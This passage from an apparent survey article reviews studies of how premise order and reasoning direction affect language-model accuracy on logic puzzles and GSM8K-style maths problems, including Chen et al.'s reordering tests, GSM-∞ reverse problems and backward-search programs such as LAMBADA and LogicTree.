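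Memorized answers do not seem to have caused the shortfall, because most models did about as well on the altered problems alone as on the originals. But training on GSM8K could still make a model too specialized. After training on solutions to GSM8K problems, Gemma 2 27B became more accurate on pairs over the first 100 steps, but that accuracy had fallen by step 400, while its accuracy on single problems kept rising.

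Hosseini and colleagues did not reverse their pairs, but they could by putting the locker problem first and explaining below it that X is the number of female Scottish unicorns. The answers would still be 6 and 48, so each pair would serve as its own control. This test would measure the direction gap in problems without conditions, and it would avoid the differences in source problems that complicate the Scheherazade comparison.

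### Later models

There appear to be no published results from either test for models released in 2025 or 2026. Miner and colleagues' abstract for NeurIPS 2025 still covers three conventional models and o1. Other researchers have continued to link problems together, but in forward order. For example, *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chains GSM8K problems to train models, not to compare directions.

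The closest later test is *R-Horizon* (2025), which covers 25 reasoning models and uses harder problems. Some come from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In one chain, the answer to a problem about a game is 809. The next problem is about a walk that takes 4 hours, a number the solver has to find by subtracting 805 from the previous answer.

| Model | Problems from | Single problems | Chains of five | Expected from independent mistakes |
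|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |

The last column gives a baseline, which is the single-problem score raised to the fifth power. Qwen3 came close to this baseline on the 2024 problems but fell far below it on the 2025 ones, although its single-problem scores were almost the same for both sets. The links have the same form in both sets, so a fixed loss of accuracy from linking can't explain the drop.

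Memory might explain some of the difference. Subtracting 805 restores the original length of the walk, just as the correct branch does in a Scheherazade chain, so a model that recognized the problem could fill in 4 hours without solving the game. In *R-Horizon*, models often gave the correct final answer after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be nearly impossible if they used the chain. Scores based on the last answer alone were therefore much higher than scores that required every answer. The authors suspect that the models had seen the problems in training.

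The grading in *R-Horizon* also gives some idea of how often a simple program misses answers. The prompt asks for a list of all the answers, and a separate language model, GPT-4.1, extracts them. *R-Horizon* compared this method with a program that looked for answers in a fixed format. For one small reasoning model, the two methods agreed 96.8% of the time on chains of two and 91.0% on chains of 16. The disagreements are much too rare to explain a score like Claude's 28%. But the prompt explicitly asked for every answer, so models were probably less likely to leave one out.

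Newer results on chain length vary even more widely. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of 16 open-weight models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 links without distractors. At 128 links, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still scored 85%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), however, seven models all scored zero on algebra problems with 11 or 12 dependent steps. GPT-4o mini solved every problem with four steps and none with five.

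*Beyond Accuracy* attributes this collapse to small errors that multiply from step to step, and gives 5% per step as an illustration. But a model with that error rate would still complete 12 steps 54% of the time, and its accuracy could not drop from perfect to zero with one extra step. Something else must have made GPT-4o mini fail at the fifth step. The number of links is therefore a poor measure of a chain's difficulty unless the links require the same kind of work.

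## Reordering the premises of a single problem

A linked chain adds conditions, altered premises and several separate calculations, so scores on it reflect more than the order of the text. Chen and colleagues made a simpler comparison by writing the premises of one problem in several orders and giving every version to the same models. They did this with logic puzzles and with GSM8K problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are for the models of early 2024.

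### A logic test with invented words

Each logic problem contains facts about Alice, a list of rules, and a conclusion to prove. The key words are invented, as in "Alice is duve" and "If duve, then dax", so world knowledge doesn't help. Each rule has one to three conditions, and every step of the proof is modus ponens. The prompt asks the model to say at each step whether it is using a fact or a rule.

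The conclusion is true in every problem, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% if only the answer counted. Chen and colleagues therefore gave credit only for a completely valid proof. In one problem, GPT-3.5-turbo used the rule "if chefe, then chade", which isn't in the list. The rule follows from two listed rules ("if chefe, then jite" and "if jite, then chade"), but the solution still counts as wrong.

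The proofs need 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number of rules, or 1,800 in all. Each problem comes with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules and with the needed rules in five different orders, which makes 15 versions of each problem and 27,000 in total.

One problem gives nine facts and 22 rules and asks whether Alice is wozz. The proof ends with "if kere and wope, then fum" and "if fum, then wozz". When the needed rules are in forward order, a reader doing forward search can reach wozz in one pass down the list. In a shuffled version, the first pass yields only four new results (rabe, thoxe, vepe and dax), and the reader reaches wozz on the fourth pass. GPT-4-turbo failed on the shuffled version, answering that it had found no clear path to fum and that the conclusion did not follow.

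### Measuring how far the order departs from the proof

The five orders differ in their Kendall tau, a number that compares the order of the rules in the text with their order in the proof. To calculate it, take every possible pair of rules and check whether the two come in the same order in both. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree, then for *n* rules:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The denominator of tau is the total number of pairs. Suppose a proof uses rules 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and the text lists them as 2, 1, 4, 3. Of the six pairs, two are reversed (1 and 2, and 3 and 4) and the other four are in the same order as in the proof, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or one third.

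Tau is 1 for forward order and −1 for backward order. Chen and colleagues also used values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. At 0.5, about a quarter of the pairs of rules are reversed from forward order, which is 16 or 17 of the 66 pairs in a problem with twelve rules.

Tau measures the distance from one particular proof, which is not quite the same as difficulty. The paper illustrates the five orders with these ten rules:

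1. If whiss, then hev.
2. If ore, then shole.
3. If hev and shole, then juck.
4. If ore and juck, then cam.
5. If shole, then tog.
6. If tog, then shep.
7. If juck and shep, then chofe.
8. If chofe and sot, then quele.
9. If cam and quele, then tess.
10. If tess, then fum.

Whiss, ore and sot must be facts, because no rule leads to them. The proof has branches, so the steps can come in more than one order. A reader could also finish in one pass if the list ran 2, 5, 6, 1, 3, 7, 8, 4, 9, 10. Nine of the 45 pairs would be out of order and tau would be only 0.6, but each rule would still come after everything it needs. A partly shuffled list can therefore be easier than its tau suggests. A fully reversed list doesn't have this advantage, because every rule in it comes before the rules that supply its conditions.

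### Accuracy in the five orders

All four models did best in forward order on the longer proofs. For proofs of 12 rules without distractors, the results for the two stronger models were:

| Model | Tau | Valid proof | Invented a fact | Invented a rule | Wrongly denied that a proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 1 (forward) | 96.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.5 | 76.0% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 10.5% |
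| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 82.0% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | −0.5 | 84.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | −1 (backward) | 84.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 1 (forward) | 88.0% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0.5 | 74.5% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 65.5% | 21.5% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | −0.5 | 59.5% | 29.0% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | −1 (backward) | 57.5% | 30.0% | 11.5% | 1.0% |

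The accuracy gap between forward and backward order was 12.5 points for GPT-4-turbo and 30.5 for PaLM 2-L. The weaker models solved almost none of these problems in any order but forward. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 30.0% in forward order to 1.5% in backward order, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's fell from 16.5% to 0.5%. Gemini's largest losses came on shorter proofs, where its forward-order accuracy was higher. With seven rules, it scored 65.5% in forward order, 25.0% in backward order and an average of 22.5% in the three shuffled orders.

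With four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored 99.0% in forward order and 99.5% in backward order. If the chance of error at each step in backward order were the same regardless of the number of rules, a score of 84% on 12 rules would imply about 94% on four. The actual score was higher, which suggests that errors at each step become more likely in backward order as the list grows.

### Why reversal affected the two models differently

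PaLM 2-L did worst when the rules were fully reversed, whereas GPT-4-turbo did worse with partly shuffled rules than with fully reversed ones. Chen and colleagues link GPT-4-turbo's result to backward search, which can use fully reversed rules in the order they appear. Neither forward nor backward search can do this with shuffled rules.

GPT-4-turbo's errors partly support this explanation. The model invented facts about as often in backward order (12.5%) as at a tau of 0.5 (11.5%). But its rate of falsely claiming that no proof existed was 10.5% at a tau of 0.5 and zero in backward order, which more than accounts for the eight-point difference in accuracy. This is consistent with the model being able to follow a reversed list from the goal to the facts but losing track in a shuffled one. It could also have read the reversed list from the bottom up, which would be forward search. The written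 proofs might show which it did, but the paper does not break them down by direction.

PaLM 2-L almost never answered that no proof existed, so reversal could not help it in the same way. Its main error was inventing facts, which became more common the further the order departed from the proof. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to apply the rules in the order of the text. If the next rule needs a fact that the model has not yet proved, the model may assert it anyway. In a fully reversed list, almost every rule needs such a fact.

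Without distracting rules, the evidence that GPT-4-turbo scored higher on reversed premises than on partly shuffled ones is weaker than the table may suggest. At 12 rules, with 200 problems in each order, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 16 points, assuming the two sets of scores are independent. With 8, 10 or 11 rules, the difference was at most 1.5 points. The evidence is much stronger for problems with 12 needed rules and five distracting ones, where GPT-4-turbo scored 72.5% in backward order and 49.5% at a tau of 0.5.

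### Distracting rules and position in the text

Distracting rules lowered accuracy in every order. These are the scores for proofs of 12 rules:

| Model | Distracting rules | Forward | Tau of 0.5 | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 96.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 80.5% | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 57.5% | 33.0% | 46.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 88.0% | 74.5% | 57.5% |
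| PaLM 2-L | 5 | 64.0% | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 36.5% | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that distractors magnify the effect of order. At 12 rules, the gap between forward and backward order does not clearly support this. For GPT-4-turbo, the gap was 12.5 points without distractors, 8 with five and 11 with ten. For PaLM 2-L, it was 30.5, 31.5 and 21 points. The results for partial shuffling support the conclusion better. At a tau of 0.5, GPT-4-turbo kept 79% of its forward score without distractors, 61% with five and 57% with ten, while PaLM 2-L kept 85%, 61% and 49%.

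Adding ten distractors lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by 39 points even when the needed rules were in forward order. Without distractors, no reordering lowered its accuracy as much. So picking out the relevant rules was at least as hard for the model as using them in an awkward order.

Some models overlook information in the middle of a long text, a problem known as "lost in the middle". To check whether this explained the results, Chen and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L problems with ten distractors and put the needed rules at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. With eight needed rules, accuracy was 67% or 68% in forward order and 39% or 40% in backward order, wherever the rules were. With 12 needed rules, their position changed accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The longest problems have only about 300 tokens, so they contain little middle text for a model to overlook.

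The same check also makes distance between the needed rules an unlikely cause. The main test scattered distractors among the needed rules, which pushed those rules further apart. On the main test's problems with eight needed rules, PaLM 2-L scored 68.5% in forward order and 39.5% in backward order, almost the same as when the needed rules were together. The check covered only one model.

### Reordering maths problems

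Chen and colleagues built the maths test, R-GSM, from GSM8K problems with at least five sentences. They left the last sentence in place, reordered the others and made small edits to keep the grammar correct. They dropped any problem that could not be reordered without changing the answer. This left 220 pairs of original and reordered problems. Of these problems, 133 have five sentences and none has more than eight.

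The paper reports each model's accuracy on all the problems and on those the model solved in their original form. Readers can use these figures to calculate how many problems each model solved only before reordering and how many only after.

| Model | Original | Reordered | Solved only in the original | Solved only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
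| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

The fall in average accuracy understates the losses. Gemini's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, but its result changed on 65 of the 220 problems, or 30%. Chen and colleagues point out that GSM8K does not necessarily present each problem in the easiest order, so a new order sometimes helps.

Reordering the premises hurt GPT-4-turbo more on problems with longer solutions. On the 49 problems that need at least six steps, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 73.5%. PaLM 2-L lost about six points on these problems, similar to its loss on the whole set.

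All four models solved the original version of one problem and failed the reordered version. In the reordered text, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he uses half of the remaining bills to pay a bill. He then triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills while getting home appears only after these steps. The question is how many $5 bills he has.

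Thomas starts with 50 twenty-dollar bills and loses 10 on the way, which leaves 40. He spends half of them and has 20, or $400. Tripling this gives $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The incorrect solution in the paper followed the order of the sentences. It halved the 50 bills, which gives 25, or $500, tripled that to $1,500, and changed it into 300 five-dollar bills. It then subtracted the 10 lost bills to get 290. The arithmetic is right, but the solution subtracts the loss after the steps it should affect and counts the lost bills as fives rather than twenties.

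Mistakes about the order of events made up 45% of the GPT-4-turbo errors that Chen and colleagues classified. Another 15% arose when a sentence depended on a quantity that the text had not yet given. In one problem, the number of gerbils depended on the number of fish, which came later in the text, so GPT-3.5-turbo instead used the number of rabbits it had just calculated. The remaining 40% of GPT-4-turbo's errors had other causes, as did more than half of the errors for the other three models.

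Some of those other errors have little to do with the order of the calculations. In one problem, a bumper car rink has 75 cars: 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green, and some yellow ones. That makes 10 green cars and 30 blue ones, which leaves 23 yellow. The reordered version only moves the sentence "The rink also has yellow cars" up one place, to just before the sentence about blue cars, so the calculations still come in the same order. But GPT-4-turbo took the sentence about blue cars to be partly about yellow ones, treated it as a mistake, and left out the blue cars, answering 75 − 22 = 53. This looks more like a misreading of the neighbouring sentence than a failure to look ahead for information.

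### Orderings that had already made a model fail

To help the annotators of R-GSM, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that tried one premise order after another until a model gave a wrong answer. The annotators could use that order for the rewritten problem if it preserved the correct answer. R-GSM therefore favours orders that lead models to wrong answers, so the drop in accuracy on it does not estimate the effect of a random reordering.

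A search like this can find failures even if a model's mistakes have nothing to do with order. A problem with five sentences, four of which can move, has 23 alternatives to the original order. Suppose a model fails at random on 5% of versions. If all 23 alternatives preserved the answer, the program would have a 69% chance (1 − 0.95²³) of finding at least one failure. Even if only ten did, the chance would be 40%.

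The real search was less effective than that, since GPT-4-turbo still solved 85% of the reordered problems. Random slips also don't easily explain a case like Thomas's bills, where all four models failed and the incorrect solution follows the sentences in order. R-GSM is therefore good evidence that some reorderings cause failures, but poor evidence of how common such reorderings are. A fairer estimate would need orders drawn at random from those that preserve the answer. Chen and colleagues do not name the model used in the search, so readers can't exclude its results.

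The logic test did not select orders in this way. The paper's most quoted figure, a fall of "over 30%", comes from the larger drops on that test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) attributes the figure to R-GSM, but the original paper's abstract gives it for deductive reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo had the largest overall fall on R-GSM, at 15.5 points. It did fail on 35% of the reordered problems whose originals it had solved, but GPT-4-turbo failed on only 10%.

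### Fine-tuned models and very short proofs

One might expect training on the task to remove the problem, at least when the proofs are short. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, tested this at Cardiff University with problems that need at most three steps. One example has three premises:

- Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere.
- Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid.
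- Alice is not timid.

The last two premises imply that Alice is judgmental, and the first then implies that she is sincere. The researchers fine-tuned eight small models, training them further on 100,000 such problems. The models learned to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any steps.

The models did almost perfectly on new problems from the same generator. The researchers then tested them on problems from two other generators, which produce only facts such as "Alice is curvy" and rules such as "Alice is not curvy or Alice is bright". They also moved the facts to different places among the premises, or repeated some of the premises. Neither change affects which conclusions follow from the premises. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score 50%.

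| Source of the test problems | Facts last | Facts in random places | Facts first | Ten repeated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator as the training set | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| "Rule priority" generator | 99.0% | 94.1% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| "Label priority" generator | 99.1% | 94.1% | 89.4% | 94.9% |

Moving the facts from the end to the beginning raised the error rate on the third set from 0.9% to 10.6%. The same move made little difference on problems from the generator that produced the training set, so the model seems to have learned something that depended on how those problems were built. Ariyani and colleagues found that this generator places facts unevenly through the text because it discards any premise that contradicts earlier ones. The published examples from Chen and colleagues' logic test use a different kind of reordering, which changes the order of the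 rules and keeps the facts after them.

Ariyani and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of premise order by training on problems with the facts in their original positions, shuffled, placed first, and placed last. The differences between the arrangements shrank, but accuracy fell on three-step problems from the "label priority" generator. Training with repeated premises also helped, though repetition still lowered accuracy on those problems. They conclude that the models rely on shortcuts even for these very simple problems.

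Rewording the premises lowered accuracy more than reordering them did. When the researchers rewrote every "or" premise as a conditional, so that "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" became "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful", accuracy on three-step problems from the original generator fell from 97.6% to 76.0%.

The models in these tests had to answer immediately. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model without the extra training, scored between 99.2% and 100% on each set when asked to reason step by step, but the researchers did not test it with the premises reordered. Some of its few mistakes came from the vocabulary. It treated "podgy" and "overweight" as synonyms, although they were unrelated in the problems. Invented words like "duve" and "dax" avoid this confusion.

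### Tests on newer models

No replication of Chen and colleagues' logic test on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. A repeat with 12 rules and no distractors might show little, because the forward version has become easy. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, all five small models without special training in reasoning solved every chain of 128 modus ponens steps, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had proved only 30% of the 12-rule conclusions. Those results do not measure the effect of reordering the rules. On the line-of-people problems, Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling the premises without rewording them changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points.

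*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026), the closest newer test of reasoning models, varies premise order along with several other features. Each premise offers two statements, at least one of which must be true, and the model has to decide whether all the premises can be true together. A standard program can solve such problems quickly, but they get harder for language models as the list grows. For one family of problems with contradictory premises, Qwen3-Next 80B was right every time with five premises and 76.7% of the time with 100. Besides reordering premises, the researchers added irrelevant ones and renamed the variables. In another family, a single premise connects two otherwise separate groups, and the researchers moved it through the list to test whether a late connection causes errors. The sharp drops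 in accuracy they report followed changes to the problems' structure, so those drops do not show a premise-order effect.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tests models on problems made up of statements by several people. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. In one example, GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom in both versions. This method led to the wrong answer with the original order but suited the shuffled order, which began with Dan's statement and ended with Alice's, so GPT-4o answered correctly only after the shuffle.

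In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most models. The problems were chosen to tempt people into particular mistakes, so the original order may have contributed to that temptation.

Order can matter even with only two premises, and which order works better can depend on the model. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests inferences from a general statement that allows exceptions, such as "birds fly", and a specific statement about one individual. On arguments of the form "birds fly, Tweety does not fly, so Tweety is presumably not a bird", GPT-4o did better when the specific statement came first, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse, with one version falling below chance. On a different form of argument, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% when the specific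 statement came first. On the simplest form, the models usually did better with the specific statement first, but often did better with the general one first if the prompt included worked examples.

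## Reversing the solution instead of the text

Reverse problems and tests of backward search change the inference itself, not just the order of the text. Models have often done worse on the backward version of these tests too, but that gap is not a premise-order effect, because a model could be unaffected by the order of the text and still be bad at algebra. Likewise, o1-preview's advantage on backward chains is not evidence that it was good at inverting arithmetic or that it searched backward from the goal.

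### Recovering a hidden quantity

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares forward and reverse problems on 18 models. The problems are generated from a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of adult owls in Bundle Ranch, and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. A program gives values to the first quantities, calculates the rest, and turns the arrows into sentences, deliberately leaving some out. For example, the text doesn't state that the total number of adult animals on the ranch is the sum of its adult owls and eagles, so the solver has to infer this.

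In a forward problem, the unknown is a quantity late in the graph. The parts always come before the total, so the solver never has to come up with a subtraction or division. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a reverse mode, in which the program builds the graph as before and calculates every value, but then hides an early quantity, gives a later one, and makes the hidden one the unknown.

The forward problem below is one of their published examples without its distractors. The reverse problem applies their method to it.

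| | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Premise that changes | The ranch has 3 adult eagles. | The ranch has 9 adult animals in total. |
| Premise that stays | It has twice as many adult owls as adult eagles. | It has twice as many adult owls as adult eagles. |
| Question | How many adult animals does it have in total? | How many adult eagles does it have? |
| Solution | 2 × 3 = 6 owls, and 3 + 6 = 9 | *x* + 2*x* = 9, so *x* = 3 |

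Turning the forward problem into the reverse one changes a premise, the question and the answer. The published example gives the number of eagles after the sentence that uses it, so its premises are out of order, but it is still a forward problem.

In the Medium set, the totals are sums like this one. The Hard set adds averages, such as the number of newborn children per adult owl, so some totals are products. Undoing a product can lead to an equation with two solutions. Suppose a ranch has twice as many blue jays as the average number of newborns per blue jay. If the average is *x*, there are 2*x* blue jays and 2*x*² newborns. If there are 8 newborns in total, *x* could be 2 or −2. To make such cases rarer, the program hides a quantity as late in the graph as possible, and it discards any problem that still leads to an equation with two solutions.

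Zhou and colleagues tested each model on problems that required more and more operations and plotted its accuracy against their number. The score is the area under this curve, from two operations to the point where accuracy falls below 5%. Accuracy is in per cent, so each additional operation at perfect accuracy adds 100 points to the score.

| Model | Medium, forward | Medium, reverse | Hard, forward | Hard, reverse |
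|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9,765 | 9,751 | 8,445 | 8,757 |
| o1-mini | 6,518 | 5,592 | 3,831 | 3,645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,613 | 3,713 | 2,725 | 2,110 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4,205 | 3,161 | 2,256 | 2,444 |
| GPT-4o | 3,074 | 1,953 | 1,592 | 1,312 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,030 | 563 | 759 | 461 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 390 | 625 | 275 | 700 |

On the Medium set, 17 of the 18 models did worse on reverse problems. The paper gives the mean difference as 604 points, or about six operations at perfect accuracy. On the Hard set, the mean difference was only 154 points, and five models did better on reverse problems. They were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Jamba 1.5 Large, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B, although the last two did better by only 15 and 5 points. (The per-model figures average about 608 and 152, slightly different from the means in the text.)

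The gap is smaller on the Hard set partly because most of the scores are lower there. But it also shrank as a share of the average forward score, from about 20% to 8%. The method of avoiding double solutions may have contributed. When the program hides a quantity late in the graph, fewer steps separate it from the stated total, so the solver has less to undo.

Zhou and colleagues think the results may reflect a "fundamental asymmetry" in how models reason. However, forward and reverse problems with the same number of operations may not take the same amount of work. In the example about the ranch, both solutions take two operations, but in the reverse one the solver must also set up an equation before calculating anything. For Mistral Large on the Hard set, the reverse curve looked like the forward curve shifted towards fewer operations. Extra work in every reverse problem could produce such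 a shift even if the model reasons the same way in both directions.

### Filling in a missing number

Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) had earlier found very large gaps with a simpler kind of reverse problem in *Fill in the Blank*. They replaced one number in an ordinary word problem with a blank, gave the model the original answer, and asked for the missing number. Weng and colleagues (2022) had used backward reasoning to check answers to forward problems, but Deb and colleagues tested it as a separate task.

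*Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2025) includes an example in which Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip. The first is after *X* miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. The stops are 25 miles apart, so *X* is 60 − 15 − 25 = 20.

The models of 2023 solved far fewer GSM8K problems in this form:

| Model | Original problem | Missing number |
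|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.0% | 6.8% |

The inverted arithmetic can explain only part of the gap. Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each problem before solving it, replacing the blank with *x* and stating the known answer in the text. The solver still had to undo the same operations, but accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1%, which closed more than half of the gap. Much of the difficulty must have come from the unusual form of the question.

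The known answer also gives the solver a way to check its work. It can put a candidate number in the blank, solve the resulting forward problem, and see whether the result matches the known answer. By combining nine attempts from three methods with this check, Deb and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy to 65.3%. This was higher than the model's score on the original problems, though the model had no such help with those.

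In Ranaldi and Pucci's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 33.8% on the same kind of GSM8K problem without worked examples, about three times the score that Deb and colleagues had reported. Differences in the prompt or model version could explain this, and either would make a single figure for the gap hard to trust. Adding five examples with chains of thought hardly helped (34.5%), but having the model paraphrase the problem raised the score to as much as 56.7%.

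Ranaldi and Pucci also removed the whole question and asked models to reconstruct it. The models did well when given a worked solution, but much worse when given only the answer. Ranaldi and Pucci acknowledge that the worked solution may contain important parts of the question, so this is a much easier task than finding a missing number.

Recent models do much better on reverse problems. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 300 backward questions, divided equally into three types. The first swaps the answer with a known quantity, the second gives an intermediate result and asks for the conditions behind it, and the third asks the solver to find a mistake in a solution, which need not involve inverted arithmetic. Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, scored 90.3% on this test before any special training, compared with 96.4% on GSM8K.

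Liu and colleagues then trained four small models on backward questions, from easy to hard, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, shorter solutions and a suitable choice between forward and backward reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 75.3% to 82.3%. Qwen3 14B improved from 90.3% to 93.0%, which is only eight more problems and could be due to chance. After training, it used backward reasoning on 79% of the backward questions and 12% of GSM8K problems. But much of the improvement in the four models came during reinforcement learning, which rewarded accuracy in general, so practice in backward reasoning may not explain all of it.

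### Programs that search from the goal

Researchers can compare search directions on the same problem by letting a program control the search. According to McGinness and Baumgartner's *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), Kazemi and colleagues at Google were the first to try backward search with language models, in 2023. Their program, LAMBADA, keeps track of the goals and calls the model for each small task.

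*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a problem whose goal is to prove that the bald eagle likes the tiger. The search finds a rule that anyone who needs and likes the dog also likes the tiger. The new goals are therefore to prove that the bald eagle needs the dog and that it likes the dog. Both are among the facts, so the proof is complete.

In these problems, a statement can be true, false or unknown. Failing to find a proof of the goal doesn't show that the goal is false, so LAMBADA also has to search for a proof of its negation.

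LogicTree, He and Roy's program, mainly searches forward. It takes one fact and asks the model which rules that fact could help satisfy. If a rule needs a second fact, the program looks for it among the known facts. It also saves each new result so that later branches can use it. He and Roy compared LogicTree with LAMBADA, ordinary chain of thought, and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several branches of reasoning and searched forward in these tests. They counted a proof as correct only if every step was valid. The table gives averages for GPT-4o over five sets of logic problems.

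| Method | Direction | Correct proofs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Mostly forward | 72.0% | 4.4 |
| LAMBADA | Backward | 81.6% | 21.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts | Forward | 83.1% | 15.7 |
| LogicTree | Forward, with backward lookups | 95.6% | 20.3 |

He and Roy also checked individual steps by hand on 100 problems. Tree of Thoughts more often drew the right conclusion from the premises it had selected, but LAMBADA more often selected relevant premises. He and Roy suggest that models make better forward inferences because their training text usually runs from premises to conclusions and because they generate text from left to right.

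The direction of search made little difference to the proportion of correct proofs. Tree of Thoughts, which searches forward, beat LAMBADA, which searches backward, by only 1.5 percentage points, while LogicTree, which also searches forward, beat Tree of Thoughts by 12.5. The better direction also depended on the problems. With GPT-4o, LAMBADA was 7 points ahead of Tree of Thoughts on PrOntoQA-OOD, a set of problems about fictional characters, and 4.3 points behind on ProofWriter.

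He and Roy give several reasons why backward search takes more steps. It has to consider both the goal and its opposite, and can't use an intermediate statement elsewhere before proving it. They also argue that the number of paths grows faster. If *m* rules lead to one goal and *n* to another, there are *m* × *n* ways to combine them, whereas forward search from two facts with *m* and *n* applicable rules has only *m* + *n* paths. But backward search doesn't have to try every combination. If the goals are separate statements such as "Dave is blue" and "Dave is cold", it can settle each on its own, remember the result, and try at most *m* + *n* rules at that level.

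In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that backward search was more accurate than forward reasoning. Their program, HBLR, translates sentences into logical notation when it can do so confidently and leaves the others in ordinary language. It then assumes that the conclusion is true and looks for premises to support it. When the researchers replaced the backward search with forward reasoning, accuracy fell on all five sets of problems, by 3.95 to 8.17 percentage points. The largest drop was on ProofWriter, from 89.4% to 81.2%.

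The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' forward version uses chain-of-thought prompting, while their backward version updates the hypothesis in each of several rounds, so the comparison changes both the direction and the amount of guidance the model gets. In a similar comparison in He and Roy's results, the backward method, LAMBADA, also outperformed chain of thought, by 9.6 points on average and by 13.2 on ProofWriter. The backward advantage disappeared only when He and Roy compared LAMBADA with forward methods that also explore several branches.

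The grading also differs, because Li and colleagues counted correct final answers, which a model can reach through a bad proof. This matters because HBLR's published pseudocode allows an invalid inference. In each round, the model produces a statement from the premises and the hypothesis, and the program accepts the hypothesis if the new statement supports either the hypothesis or the premises. This is sound if the new statement is enough to prove the hypothesis, but not if the statement merely follows from the hypothesis, as a wet street follows from rain without proving that it rained.

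Li and colleagues also found that backward search wasted less text. When they removed unnecessary steps from solutions on ProofWriter, 81.6% remained for HBLR and 59.1% for SymbCoT, an existing forward method. This is compatible with He and Roy's finding that backward search takes more steps, because He and Roy also counted dead ends, and a search can try many of these and still produce a concise proof.

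### Asking for a direction in the prompt

McGinness and Baumgartner described a search strategy in the prompt and had the model carry it out. They call forward search "bottom-up" and backward search "top-down". A third strategy, the magic set transformation, works back from the goal to find the relevant premises, then forward from them to the answer. The problems take one to three steps, include distractors, and contain statements that are false in the real world, so general knowledge doesn't help. Each score in the table comes from about 300 true-or-false questions, on which guessing would score 50%.

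| Model | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemini Pro | 72% | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 97% | 95% | 94% |
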